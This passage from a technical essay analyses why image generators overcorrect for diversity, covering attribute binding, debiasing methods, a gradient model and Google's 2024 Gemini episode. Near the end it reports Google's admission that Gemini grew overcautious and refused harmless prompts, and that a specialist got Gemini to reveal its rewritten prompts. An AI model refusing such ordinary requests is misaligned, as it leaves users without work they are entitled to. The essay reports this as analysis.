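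CLIP does better than a pure bag of words. Suppose that its encoding points to the right pairing in a proportion a of such prompts and to the wrong one in the rest. A well-trained model would allow for those errors, showing non-white senators in 0.4a of pictures when the encoding points to 2020 and in 0.4(1 − a) when it points to 1790. The gap between the two prompts then shrinks from 0.4 to

0.4 (2a − 1)²

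If a is 0.9, about 7 per cent of the senators for 1790 and 33 per cent of those for 2020 are non-white. If a is 0.75, the figures are 15 and 25 per cent, so an encoder that is right three times out of four would lose three quarters of the difference between the two years.

The example's wording is also awkward for CLIP. Its causal mask keeps both dates out of the vector for "senator", and the vector for "nurse" can include only the wrong date, 1790. "A 1790 senator beside a 2020 nurse" would at least put each date before its noun. A diffusion transformer may still use word order to match each date to the right person.

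### People whose identities the prompt specifies

The closest experiments with people use skin colour and nationality instead of dates. In 2023 the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and his colleagues asked the image generator Midjourney for scenes such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white kids* (2023), Midjourney did well when they asked for only the doctors or only the children. When they asked for both, it almost always made the children Black, and Alenichev estimated that it made the doctors white in 22 of more than 350 pictures.

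At most 22 pictures, or about 6 per cent, show white doctors with Black children, which is what Midjourney would have drawn if it had swapped the two attributes. In most of the others, the word "white" seems to have had no effect. Either Midjourney also applied "Black African" to the children, or the usual look of photographs from aid campaigns outweighed the prompt's description of the children.

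Prompts for traditional African healers helping white children came closer to swapping the two people's traits. Of 152 pictures, 25 showed white men in beads and boldly printed clothes, so the skin colour had moved to the wrong person while "African" still determined the dress. Only one picture in the whole exercise showed a Black figure tending to a white child. Alenichev stressed that this was not a rigorous study, and Midjourney did not explain how it produced the pictures, so the results can't be traced to its text encoder. Meta's generator drew a similar complaint in April 2024, which OECD's *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) records as an AI incident.

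In the senator example, the prompt only implies what the people look like. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* describes a small test of a similar prompt, in which a doctor from Ghana talks to a child at a hospital in Oslo. Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and the Russian system Kandinsky each made 16 pictures, and none of the 48 showed a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. Such a pair should have turned up at least occasionally, though other pairs would also be correct. The test had no control pictures of the doctor alone and the child alone, so one can't tell whether the generators confused the two cues or ignored one of them.

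*When Cultures Meet* (Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, with 9,000 pictures, but each picture has only one person. Its prompts place someone from one country in front of a landmark from another, such as a Vietnamese girl at the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested AltDiffusion and a smaller version of FLUX.1 with both simple prompts and longer ones written by several language-model agents. With FLUX.1, the longer prompts raised a score for knowledge of landmarks from 0.43 to 0.57. They also made the match between pictures and captions vary less when the researchers changed the person's age, gender or nationality, with the difference falling from 0.34 to 0.22.

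Both scores are based on CLIP's similarity between picture and caption, which is a poor way to detect attributes given to the wrong person or object. The task also requires less attribute binding than the senator example, because a girl and a bridge are hard to confuse. The landmark's country could still influence the girl's appearance, but these scores would not measure that error separately.

### Two occupations with gender left open

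Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, tested how adding a second person to a prompt changes the gender an image generator gives a person whose gender isn't stated. They combined 20 occupations that people associate with men and 20 that people associate with women into 800 prompts for DALL·E 3, each asking for one person on the left and one on the right. Human annotators then judged whether each person looked masculine or feminine. The stereotype score is the percentage of people in the images who fit the stereotype minus the percentage who don't, so 0 means no overall tendency toward or against the stereotype.

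The score was 10 for people drawn alone and 47 for pairs, and over 74 per cent of the pictures of pairs showed a stereotype. Nearly all of the change came from the occupations associated with men. People in those occupations scored −30 when drawn alone (35 per cent looked masculine) and 50 when drawn in pairs (about 75 per cent). The single-person figure comes from only three pictures per occupation, but a difference of 40 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

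DALL·E 3 therefore varied gender quite differently depending on who else was in the picture, even though the prompt didn't specify anyone's gender. This is a failure of diversity in a two-person prompt, not a failure to bind a stated gender, and keeping better track of who has which attribute would not necessarily fix it. If DALL·E 3 sometimes put the two occupations on the wrong sides, the annotators would have matched each gender to the wrong job in those images, which would have made the stereotype look weaker than it was.

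Wan and Chang also tried an instruction saying that anyone can hold either occupation regardless of gender. For prompts that paired a powerful role with a junior one, the instruction moved the score from 19 to −11, replacing a mild stereotype with its opposite. Their alternative, FairCritic, has a vision-language model inspect several pictures and suggest corrections for the next round. It lowered the score for occupations from 47 to 2 and the score for powerful and junior roles to 5.

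Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, used prompts that identify two people but leave open which one has a particular role, such as the person who failed to help. Four proprietary systems, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, gave the role to the stereotyped person in 25.9 per cent of photographic pictures on average. The rate was 18.2 percentage points higher for four-panel comics, which have to show more of the story.

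FLUX.1 and SDXL looked almost free of bias on the same test, with 93.6 per cent of their pictures classed as neutral. Park and colleagues attribute this to the systems' limited ability to depict the people and situations in the prompts. A picture can't show a stereotype about a cue it omits, so a low bias score is poor evidence that a system handled two people correctly.

Older systems often fail before binding becomes an issue. Wan and Chang dropped Stable Diffusion 2 from their main experiment because it seldom drew both people. *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) tested about 30 models and found that even the best had trouble drawing the right number of people and keeping their identities from blending.

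### How features leak from one figure to another

Blending can occur even when the prompt gives neither figure an adjective. When asked for a cow and a horse, FLUX.1 drew a horse whose ears and mouth looked partly like a cow's. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic leakage, the unintended transfer of related features between distinct things. In a diffusion transformer, a position where the horse is forming can take in information from the word "cow" and from the part of the picture where the cow is forming. The same process could carry skin colour or period dress from one person to the other.

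Their method, DeLeaker, changes the attention scores while the picture is forming and leaves the model's weights alone. In the first few steps it finds the region for each animal by checking which positions attend most to that animal's word. From then on, it adjusts the score s of each position in a region as follows, before the scores become attention weights:

| What the position attends to | New score |
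|---|---|
| The word for its own animal | αs, with α greater than 1 |
| The word for the other animal | −∞, which gives a weight of zero |
| The other animal's region, if s > μ + βσ | −∞ |
| Anything else | s |

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores between the two regions, and β sets how unusual a score must be before the method removes it. The method keeps ordinary attention between the regions, because two animals that hug or fight have to fit together in the image.

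Ventura, Toker and colleagues tested this on 840 FLUX.1 pictures of animal pairs, all selected because they showed leakage, so the results don't measure how often leakage occurs. According to an automatic judge, DeLeaker improved 55.8 per cent of the pictures and made 18.8 per cent worse. Human judges, who saw a sample based on 60 prompts, found an improvement in 67.8 per cent. Describing each animal's appearance in the prompt improved 46.7 per cent and made 27.6 per cent worse, so any user can get part of the benefit this way.

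Strengthening each region's attention to its own word achieved 90 per cent of the major improvements without the other two changes. Weakening attention between the words made the results worse. Ventura, Toker and colleagues conclude that leakage comes from faulty alignment between text and image, not from either one alone. This evidence doesn't entirely rule out the text encoder as a cause, because they weakened attention inside the image model, after T5 had already mixed information between the words. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* traces a related problem in editing to the encoder, whose end-of-text vector gathers attributes from the whole prompt.

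Animals are also an easier case than senators, because the word "cow" or "horse" is enough to indicate what the animal looks like, while a senator looks different in 1790 and in 2020. Stronger attention to "senator" would help only if its vector contained the right date, or if the method treated "senator from 1790" as a unit.

### Changing each person separately

Some diversity interventions create a similar problem by changing everyone at once. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) examined one called Embedding Arithmetic, which adds a vector for a demographic group to CLIP's pooled vector. The pooled vector conditions the whole picture, so the addition pushes every person in it towards the same group.

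Their own method first uses the image model's attention maps to find the area M_i that each person occupies. It then assigns each person a group at random and computes a separate prediction v_i with that group's vector added. If v is the ordinary prediction, the model follows

v + λ Σ_i M_i (v_i − v)

where λ sets the strength of the change. Each person's correction thus applies only within that person's area.

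The evaluation used 4,500 generated pictures for each combination of method and model, with two to four people of the same occupation in each picture. In the table, diversity within a picture is 0 when everyone has the same race and gender, and 1 when the people are as mixed as their number allows. Racial imbalance is measured across all the pictures together, and 0 means that each race has an equal share.

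| | Diversity within a picture, FLUX.1 | Racial imbalance, FLUX.1 | Diversity within a picture, SD 3.5 | Racial imbalance, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| One change for everyone | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| A separate change for each person | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The single change nearly balanced the totals by making the people in each picture more alike. The separate changes show that both image models can draw people of different groups side by side if the information for each person reaches the right area. For two people, the method increased generation time from 7.8 to 12.3 seconds.

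It is still an unconditional rule. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön concede that it would vary the gender of "four male doctors", and they suggest using a parser to switch it off for people the prompt describes explicitly. That would not be enough for the senator and the nurse, because the method finds people without identifying which is which, and the date only implies who the senator could be. DeLeaker's word-based regions might identify them, but another component would still have to choose a suitable range for each.

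### How often two cues compete

The publicised cases of overcorrection rarely involve this difficulty. A report by The Verge, excerpted on downes.ca, discusses Gemini's pictures of "a US senator from the 1800s" and its later refusal to draw German soldiers from the Nazi period. Reason lists "America's Founding Fathers", "Vikings" and "the Pope". Each of these prompts names one person or group in one context, so the cue cannot attach to the wrong person.

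Gemini's images of Black and Asian Nazi soldiers also do not show the symptom of exchanged dates. People recognised the figures as Nazi soldiers, so the period evidently affected the images, but it did not limit who wore the uniform.

These cases became famous because they were striking, so they don't show how often users ask for two people under different cues. Binding matters less when the nouns make the context clear, as in "a Viking beside an astronaut", and the newest systems may be better at it. In an example from *WeGenBench* (2026), GPT-Image-2 and Hunyuan gave several objects the right colours and materials, while GLM-Image and Z-Image-Turbo still mixed them up. A Ghanaian doctor with a Norwegian patient is an ordinary request, and it needs the same kind of binding as a rarer one, such as a senator from 1790 beside a nurse from 2020.

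## Training a generator to diversify only in some contexts

A generator may receive all the information it needs and still diversify everyone, because nothing in its training depended on the contextual cue. This can happen when a prompt names only one person or group, as in most of the publicised failures. In this rival explanation, the problem is the choice of training examples rather than the text encoder. A model with two features is enough to show how it works.

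### A rule with two features

Let x_p = 1 if the prompt mentions a person, and let x_c = 1 if it contains a cue that settles who the person is. Otherwise each is 0. Suppose that the generator widens the range of people whenever

w_p x_p + w_c x_c + b > 0

With w_p = 2, w_c = −2 and b = −1, the sum is 1 for "a doctor", −1 for "a German soldier in 1943" and −1 for "a mountain lake". The generator diversifies only the doctor, so the rule is conditional. For these prompts, the encoder only has to indicate that the cue is present, without binding it to a particular person. A prompt about two people would need a separate x_c for each of them.

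To see what training does, let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be the probability that the generator diversifies when the sum is z. Let y = 1 if a training example calls for a varied group and 0 if it doesn't. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient on the cue's weight is

∂L/∂w_c = (σ(z) − y) x_c

Suppose the developer trains only on occupations and on prompts without people. Then x_c = 0 in every example, so the gradient for the weight on x_c is always 0, and if that weight starts at 0, it stays there. Training can still reach w_p = 2 and b = −1, which gives the right answer for every training prompt. But the sum is also 1 for the German soldier, so the generator diversifies him too, as it does people in any other context. A better encoder would not change this, because the encoder already encodes the cue perfectly.

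Counterexamples are training prompts with a person and a cue, for which y = 0. Their gradient on w_c is σ(z), which is always positive, so every step lowers w_c. If w_p and b stay fixed and the step size is 1, w_c goes from 0 to −0.73 and then to −1.30. After these two steps, the sum for the soldier is −0.30, so the rule is conditional. If the other weights also change, the path is less direct, but gradient descent with small enough steps still reaches a conditional rule.

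If the encoder drops the cue, x_c is 0 even for the counterexamples. The generator then receives the same input for them as for doctors, but with the opposite label, so it can only learn an intermediate rate for both. If the encoder passes the cue on at a tenth of its normal strength, w_c has to be ten times as large and its gradient is a tenth as large, so learning takes about a hundred times as many steps.

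| | Training without counterexamples | Training with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder keeps the cue | Diversifies everyone | Diversifies only where the prompt leaves people open |
| Encoder drops the cue | Diversifies everyone | Diversifies everyone at an intermediate rate |

Training without counterexamples produces the same outcome with both encoders, so overcorrection after such training is not evidence that the generator's encoder lost the cue.

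The choice of counterexamples matters too. Suppose all the counterexamples, and no other training prompts, are about soldiers. A feature for "soldier" then gets the same gradient as the cue, so both weights might fall to −1 instead of the cue's weight alone falling to −2. For "a soldier in 2023", the sum is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the generator is about to stop diversifying modern soldiers. Matched pairs, such as a German soldier in 1943 and one in 2023, prevent this because only the date predicts the label.

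### Prior knowledge and overlapping features

In a real generator, the cue's weight rarely starts at 0. Before any tuning for diversity, SDXL already varied the people it generated according to the century in the prompt, so an intervention builds on that learned association.

An intervention that ignores context might multiply the odds of showing a woman by the same factor for every prompt. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found women in only 4 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of a CEO, or odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying those odds by 24 would raise the share to half. If the generator originally showed women in 0.1 per cent of pictures of a pope and 1 per cent of pictures of a soldier from 1943 (both figures are invented), the same factor would raise those shares to about 2 per cent and 20 per cent. An unconditional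 intervention can therefore look conditional when the generator's prior knowledge is strong, and a method that passes a test with popes may still fail with soldiers.

An image generator's prior knowledge is often tied firmly to a single word. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) generated 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Their prompts named the occupation alone, with a fitting scene or with an unrelated scene. Composition and camera framing changed most between prompts, while gender, typical clothing and tools largely stayed the same. According to the automatic labels, three of the four systems made every dancer female with all three kinds of prompt.

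That isn't a failure to respond to a cue, because a park or a kitchen doesn't determine who a dancer is. Kolli and colleagues also excluded culture-specific scenes and did not test dates or nationalities. But if the association comes mainly from the word "dancer", changing it will probably affect most prompts containing that word. The same may be true of "soldier", including in prompts for a soldier in 1943.

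The two-feature model also treats its features as separate, but the vectors for "a soldier" and "a German soldier in 1943" overlap heavily, so training on one prompt changes the output for the other. This is useful when diversity spreads from doctors to dentists, but harmful when it spreads to a prompt with a cue. The feature x_c is also a simplification. An encoder may preserve "German" and "1943" without having a single feature that indicates that the prompt settles who appears. The network would have to compute that from the words and from historical information learned in training. Its nonlinear layers make this possible, but they could also tie the new behaviour to something incidental, such as the wording of the training prompts.

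### Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

The most direct way to build in diversity is to train the generator on the mix of people it produces. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) does this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a chosen target distribution, such as half women and half men. At each training step, the generator makes a batch of pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face. The method then assigns each picture a target group so that the batch would match the target distribution with as little change as possible. If 20 of 24 pictures show men, it assigns "woman" to roughly the eight that the classifier rates as least clearly male and leaves the other men unchanged.

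The loss has three parts:

L = L_align + λ_img L_img + λ_face L_face

L_align is small when the classifier's estimates agree with the assigned groups. L_img penalises differences from the picture the original generator makes from the same noise, and L_face keeps the faces close to real photographs. The exact gradient through all the denoising steps grew too large and erratic to be useful, so Shen and colleagues used a simplified version that treats the steps separately.

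They trained on 1,000 occupations, always using the prompt "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". Balancing gender and race together reduced the average gap between the shares of men and women from 67 to 16 percentage points on 50 new occupations. Their measure of racial imbalance, the average difference in frequency between pairs of groups, fell from 0.42 to 0.09. With four groups, this measure is 0.5 when everyone belongs to the same group.

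Most of these experiments tuned the text encoder and left the U-Net unchanged. In a comparison on gender only, tuning the U-Net with the CLIP encoder frozen worked about as well. It left a gap of 22 points, compared with 23 for tuning the encoder, though it sometimes spoiled skin texture. The frozen encoder therefore did not prevent the generator from learning a diversity rule for occupations.

The target distribution D is the same for every prompt, so the loss rewards diversifying in the same way whatever the context. When Shen and colleagues set a target of 25 per cent old people for all occupations, the average share of old people rose from 20.2 to 24.8 per cent, and the standard deviation between occupations fell from 26 to 9 percentage points. The original generator had drawn senators only as old people, so its encoder passed on enough to distinguish them from other occupations. Training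 weakened the link between occupation and age because the target ignored the occupation. This supports the rival explanation, although the experiment did not test history or nationality.

Few of their test prompts contained a cue. The closest to a nationality test is the caption "English writer and essayist". Its gender gap fell from 86 to 37 points, and its racial imbalance fell from 0.50 to 0.38. At 0.38, between 18 and 36 per cent of the pictures show people outside the largest group. The drop of 0.12 in racial imbalance is slightly more than the average of 0.09 for the 40 web captions in that test, so the word "English" did not visibly reduce the tuning's effect. This is only one prompt, and the result isn't an error, since English writers today come from many backgrounds. The same change would be wrong for an English writer of 1600, but they did not test a prompt of that kind.

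They also compared the original and tuned generators on 19 prompts by real users, with six pictures from each. The rapper Juice WRLD and the actress Elizabeth Olsen remained recognisable, but the tuned generator seemed to depict Snoop Dogg less accurately. A prompt for a painting of a woman still produced only women. The lead author made these judgements by inspecting the pictures. *LightFair* (2025), which also debiases the text encoder, reports a similar check on 16 user prompts, in which Cristiano Ronaldo and Taylor Swift looked almost the same as before.

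The occupation training included no prompts instructing either generator to preserve celebrities' faces. Those faces probably stayed the same because a famous name is so strongly associated with one face, much like the pope in the odds example. Shen and colleagues' penalty for changing the picture may also have helped. Success with celebrities is therefore a poor guide to how the same generator would depict an anonymous soldier or the holder of a minor historical office.

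The loss would work just as well with a target D(x) that depends on the prompt x. For "a German soldier in 1943", D(x) could follow historical records. The developer could also drop L_align for prompts with cues and keep only L_img, which would preserve the original generator's behaviour, including its mistakes. Shen and colleagues already mixed occupations, sports, captions with varied styles and descriptions of people in a single training run, so adding historical prompts would be a small change.

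### Tokens that the sampler adds to every prompt

ITI-GEN leaves the generator unchanged and learns extra tokens to put after the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ITI-GEN*, start from about 25 reference photographs for each category, such as people with light or dark skin. For categories i and j, training minimises

1 − cos(Δ_I, Δ_P)

where Δ_I is the difference between CLIP's average image vectors for the two sets of photographs, and Δ_P is the difference between its text vectors for the prompt with each category's tokens. A second term keeps the extended prompt's vector close to the original's. Each category gets three tokens, and learning them takes about five minutes on one graphics processor.

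The variety comes from the sampler, which chooses a category for each picture with equal probability and adds its tokens. This choice doesn't depend on the prompt, so the method has no equivalent of w_c. If a user asks for the Pope, half of the pictures get the tokens for a woman, whatever information the encoder has about popes. Some of those pictures might still show a man, because the title can outweigh the tokens. CLIP's causal mask lets the added tokens attend to the words before them, so their effect could also be weaker after "Pope" than after "doctor". But Zhang and colleagues learned the tokens from neutral prompts such as "a headshot of a person", and that training doesn't encourage such a difference.

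In tests, the generated headshots of a person, a professor, a doctor, a worker and a firefighter were almost perfectly balanced by gender. Several later methods start from equally neutral prompts. For example, *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) forms clusters from "a photo of a person" and uses them to diversify occupations.

Developers could make ITI-GEN conditional by having another component detect the cue and decide whether to add the tokens. The image model would need no further training.

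### Editing the cross-attention weights

A third approach calculates new weights directly, without training on pictures. Orgad and colleagues introduced it as TIME, the method that Arad and colleagues later compared with their own edit to the text encoder. TIME changes the matrices that turn token vectors into keys and values in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. To make CEOs less uniformly male, it takes each token vector c_i from "a CEO" and the vector c_i\* for the same token in "a female CEO". With W₀ as the old matrix and v_i\* = W₀c_i\* as the desired output, it finds the matrix W that minimises

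Σ_i ‖W c_i − v_i\*‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖²

The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. A search over λ sets the strength of the edit for each profession, with half women and half men as the goal. The problem has an exact solution, and for a single vector c it is

W = W₀ + (v\* − W₀c) cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²)

For any other vector d, the output therefore changes in proportion to c · d. If c is the vector for "soldier" in "a soldier" and d is its vector in a prompt with a cue, the two probably point in similar directions, and most of the edit carries over. This corresponds to a cue weight stuck at 0. The calculation never included the prompt with the cue, so nothing in the solution keeps that prompt's output from changing.

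Such spillover between neighbouring concepts occurred in the experiments. In a general test with 104 edits, prompts that should have been unaffected gave the expected result 90.1 per cent of the time before the edit and 68.3 per cent after it. Editing "software developer" towards women also produced more female CEOs. The average deviation from an equal split of men and women fell from 0.57 to 0.28, where 0 is perfect balance and 1 means only one gender. The edits overshot for some professions, such as teachers, where the share of women dropped from 85 to 35 per cent.

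Gender cues in prompts still worked after editing. After edits towards men, "a female [profession]" produced women 99.7 per cent of the time. "A pregnant doctor" produced only women after an edit that balanced "physician", although the edit included no prompt about pregnancy. "Pregnant" implies a gender without naming one, so the generator's prior knowledge can preserve the effect of an implicit cue without any counterexample. This would not follow from the gradient argument for the simple model, but pregnancy is about as strong a cue to gender as a prompt can contain.

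Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the general penalty with a list P of prompts to preserve. With E as the list of concepts to edit, their method minimises

Σ_(i∈E) ‖W c_i − v_i\*‖² + Σ_(j∈P) ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

The solution is

W = (Σ_E v_i\* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W₀ c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

To diversify a profession, the algorithm sets v_i\* = W₀(c_i + α₁a₁ + … + α_p a_p), where the a's are vectors for words such as "male" and "female" and the α's are their weights. It generates pictures, compares the proportions with the target and adjusts the α's. Once a profession is within 5 percentage points of the target, it moves from the edit set E to the preserve set P, so that later edits don't disturb it. Across 35 professions, the average deviation from an equal split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, compared with 0.44 for TIME in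 the same test.

A prompt in P works like a counterexample. The developer could add "a German soldier in 1943" to P while editing "a soldier", and the second sum would penalise any change to that prompt. Gandikota and colleagues used P to protect artists' styles and already balanced professions, but not historical prompts. Later work such as *SPEED* (2025) also protects a list of concepts, but is meant to erase others, for instance by turning Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

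How well such protection works depends on the encoder. Suppose c and d are unit vectors with cosine similarity ρ, and the edit must move the output for c to its target without changing the output for d. The smallest matrix change that does this is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large as the smallest one for c alone. This ratio is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99, and no such edit exists at ρ = 1. Larger changes are more likely to disturb other prompts.

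With CLIP, ρ can be exactly 1, because the causal mask gives "soldier" the same vector in "a German soldier in 1943" and "a German soldier in 2023". An edit that acts on that vector must treat both years alike. The vectors for the year and the end-of-text token differ, and so would those for "soldier" if the date came first. The encoder therefore limits edits that act on a single token's vector when the relevant context comes later in the prompt, but a fine-tuned U-Net can combine information from several tokens.

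### Tests on historical and cultural prompts

Only one of the methods in the table below comes with a test on historical roles.

| Method | What it changes | Historical, national or named-person prompts in its main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | text encoder, U-Net or both | celebrities, judged by eye, and one English writer |
| *LightFair* | text encoder | celebrities, judged by eye |
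| Zhang and colleagues (ITI-GEN) | tokens after the prompt | none |
| Orgad and colleagues (TIME) | cross-attention weights | none, but some prompts that state or imply gender |
| Gandikota and colleagues | cross-attention weights | none for diversity |
| *FairImagen* | encoded prompt | three historically male roles |

The method in *FairImagen* projects out the directions in the prompt's vectors that separate groups such as men and women, then adds some random variation along them. *FairImagen* tests this method with Stable Diffusion 3 on "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France", and most of the people in the images were still men. A comparison method, which assigned male and female prompts evenly, produced more women for these roles.

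The paper treats this as evidence that the method adapts to context, but a weaker intervention would give a similar result. On ordinary occupations, the less common gender made up about 28 per cent of the people with the method, 37 per cent with the evenly assigned prompts and 8 per cent with the unmodified generator (gender balance scores of 0.56, 0.73 and 0.17). The projection produced fewer women than the comparison method even where more women would have been welcome. A test of three roles with very strong associations can't distinguish a rule that depends on context from a mild one that applies everywhere, and this test did not cover race.

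In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) built a broader benchmark, DivBench, with 60 prompts and 100 pictures for each. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer", leave gender and race open. Another twenty, such as "pope", imply a gender, and the last twenty, such as "samurai", "Maasai person" and "Roman legionary", imply a race. Precision is the share of depicted groups that the prompt allows, and recall is the share of allowed groups that appear. Overcorrection lowers precision, while a lack of diversity lowers recall.

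Nearly all of the nine generators in the comparison had high precision, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose only text encoder is CLIP. Adobe Firefly was the exception, but it had the highest recall. A generator that drew white men for every prompt would do badly on "Maasai person" and "geisha", so Stable Diffusion's precision suggests that these cues affect the picture. The evidence is limited because some prompts, such as "actress", nearly give the answer, and any group counts as correct for the open prompts, so they can only help precision. Some labels are also debatable, such as the race assigned to "Olympic medal winner".

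Friedrich and colleagues then added diversity to Stable Diffusion 3.5 in three ways. The first pushed each picture towards a randomly chosen gender and race regardless of the prompt, which led to inappropriate changes. The second used the language model Llama 3 to decide which attributes the prompt left open, and applied the same kind of push only to those. The third wrote Llama 3's choices into the prompt. Both methods that used Llama 3 had better precision and recall than the random one, and rewriting the prompt scored highest.

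The text encoder and image model were the same in all three cases, so neither prevents diversity from depending on context when another component makes the decision. However, this does not show that the encoder could have provided the basis for that decision. Friedrich and colleagues say the language model makes up for the limited contextual awareness of encoders such as CLIP, a milder form of the original claim. The random method's failure does not support that view, because the method never used the prompt to decide whom to show. Friedrich and colleagues also say that fine-tuning like that of Shen and colleagues tends to diversify too much, but their comparison did not include a fine-tuned generator.

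More recent work has made selectivity an explicit goal, though sometimes a narrow one. *EquiSteer* (2026) aims to balance the images generated for "a photo of a doctor" while leaving those for "a photo of a male doctor" unchanged, where the user has stated the attribute. A date or an office only implies the attribute, so a method could meet this goal and still change the soldiers in an image set in 1943.

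### An experiment to separate the two explanations

None of these papers compares the same generator after training with and without counterexamples. *FairImagen* varied the text encoder instead, replacing CLIP with T5 or OpenCLIP, and the gender balance score for occupations stayed between 0.56 and 0.57. Those prompts contain no cues, so the comparison can't show whether a different encoder would help with prompts that do.

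A suitable experiment would use two copies of one generator, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the text encoder frozen in both. Researchers would fine-tune the first copy's U-Net on occupations alone, using Shen and colleagues' loss function. They would fine-tune the second copy's U-Net on the same occupations and several hundred matched pairs of prompts, such as a German soldier in 1943 and one in 2023, with a separate target distribution for each prompt. The first copy would get extra occupations so that both had the same amount of training.

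The test prompts should involve countries, periods and roles that neither copy saw in training. Some should be prompts where the original generator already gets a few per cent of the people wrong, because popes and celebrities are too easy. With 200 pictures per prompt, the standard error on a share of 20 per cent is just under 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish that share clearly from one near zero.

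If the second copy followed the new cues and the first did not, the missing counterexamples would explain the failure, and the frozen encoder would have been good enough. If the second copy could not fit even its own training pairs and produced similar proportions for 1943 and 2023, the information would be missing from the encoder's output or too weak for this U-Net to use. Repeating the experiment with a diffusion transformer would help show whether the U-Net was the obstacle.

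The second copy might also learn its training pairs but fail on new periods and countries, which would mean it had memorised particular word combinations without learning when a cue determines who appears. An encoder based on a language model might do better here because it could combine facts that CLIP leaves spread across separate words. To find out, the researchers would have to train a generator with each encoder on the same counterexamples.

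Shen and colleagues needed about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors for one fine-tuning run, so training the two copies would take a moderate amount of computing, roughly 770 processor-hours. Someone would also have to choose defensible historical targets.

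## Prompt instructions, prompt rewriting and stronger encoders

Until someone runs that experiment, the best substitute evidence comes from cases where only the prompt or the encoder changed. If rewording the prompt is enough to make the right people appear in a picture, the encoder could already carry the necessary information, and the failure had another cause.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

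In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it soon renamed Gemini. Within three weeks, Google had stopped it from generating images of people. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) mentions complaints about Black founding fathers, a female pope, and gay couples when users had asked for straight ones.

Raghavan explained for Google on 23 February that the tuning meant to vary the people in the pictures had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless prompts. He added that prompts for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical context, should get accurate pictures. Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said that Google would keep varying the people shown for open-ended prompts such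 as a person walking a dog, according to Fortune (2024). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later conceded that the feature had been applied "too bluntly" to historical figures, Mobile World Live reported.

These statements describe a rule without the necessary exceptions, as the rival explanation predicts. None mentions a component that couldn't recognise the exceptions. But the statements are brief and come from the company at fault, and "tuning" could mean that Google fine-tuned the image model, fine-tuned the chatbot, or edited the chatbot's instructions.

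The image model behind the Gemini pictures was Imagen 2. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* describes it as diffusion-based, and Google DeepMind's *Imagen 2* adds that the training captions included extra descriptions. Neither names the text encoder. The first Imagen used a frozen T5-XXL, according to Google Research, so Imagen 2 may well have used T5 or another language model, but that is a guess. The claim that CLIP's weak binding caused the Gemini pictures therefore assumes that Imagen 2 used CLIP, which Google has not said.

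There is better evidence that Gemini changed users' prompts. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that Gemini rewrote them to make the pictures more diverse. McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* describes how Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, got Gemini to reveal its modified prompts and found that they explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. A report in the AI Incident Database gives "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of terms that Gemini seemed to insert. Google's account does not mention rewriting.

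The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a journalist's informal test. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) reports that ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, made historically accurate pictures when asked for people from medieval England. ImageFX has no Gemini chatbot between the user and the image model. The article doesn't give the number of pictures, and ImageFX may have used a different version of Imagen 2 or different settings. Still, if Imagen 2's encoder could not represent "medieval England", ImageFX should have had the same trouble as Gemini.

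If Gemini did turn "a Viking" into "a South Asian Viking", the pictures are evidence that the encoder worked, because the image model has to receive both descriptions and apply them to the same person. The couples also fit a rewriting rule that chooses each person's gender independently, with equal chances. Under that rule, half of all couples would be same-sex, even when the prompt said "straight".

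Imagen 2's text encoder, the exact instructions and the proportion of historical prompts that went wrong remain unknown. Google may have adjusted the image model as well as the prompts.

### DALL·E 3 and its rewritten prompts

OpenAI had been changing prompts in this way since July 2022, when it began inserting hidden terms such as "Black" or "female" into prompts for DALL·E 2. According to a company statement quoted by McKay, it did this only for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". This condition doesn't exclude prompts whose context implies race or gender, such as "a pope" or "a German soldier in 1943".

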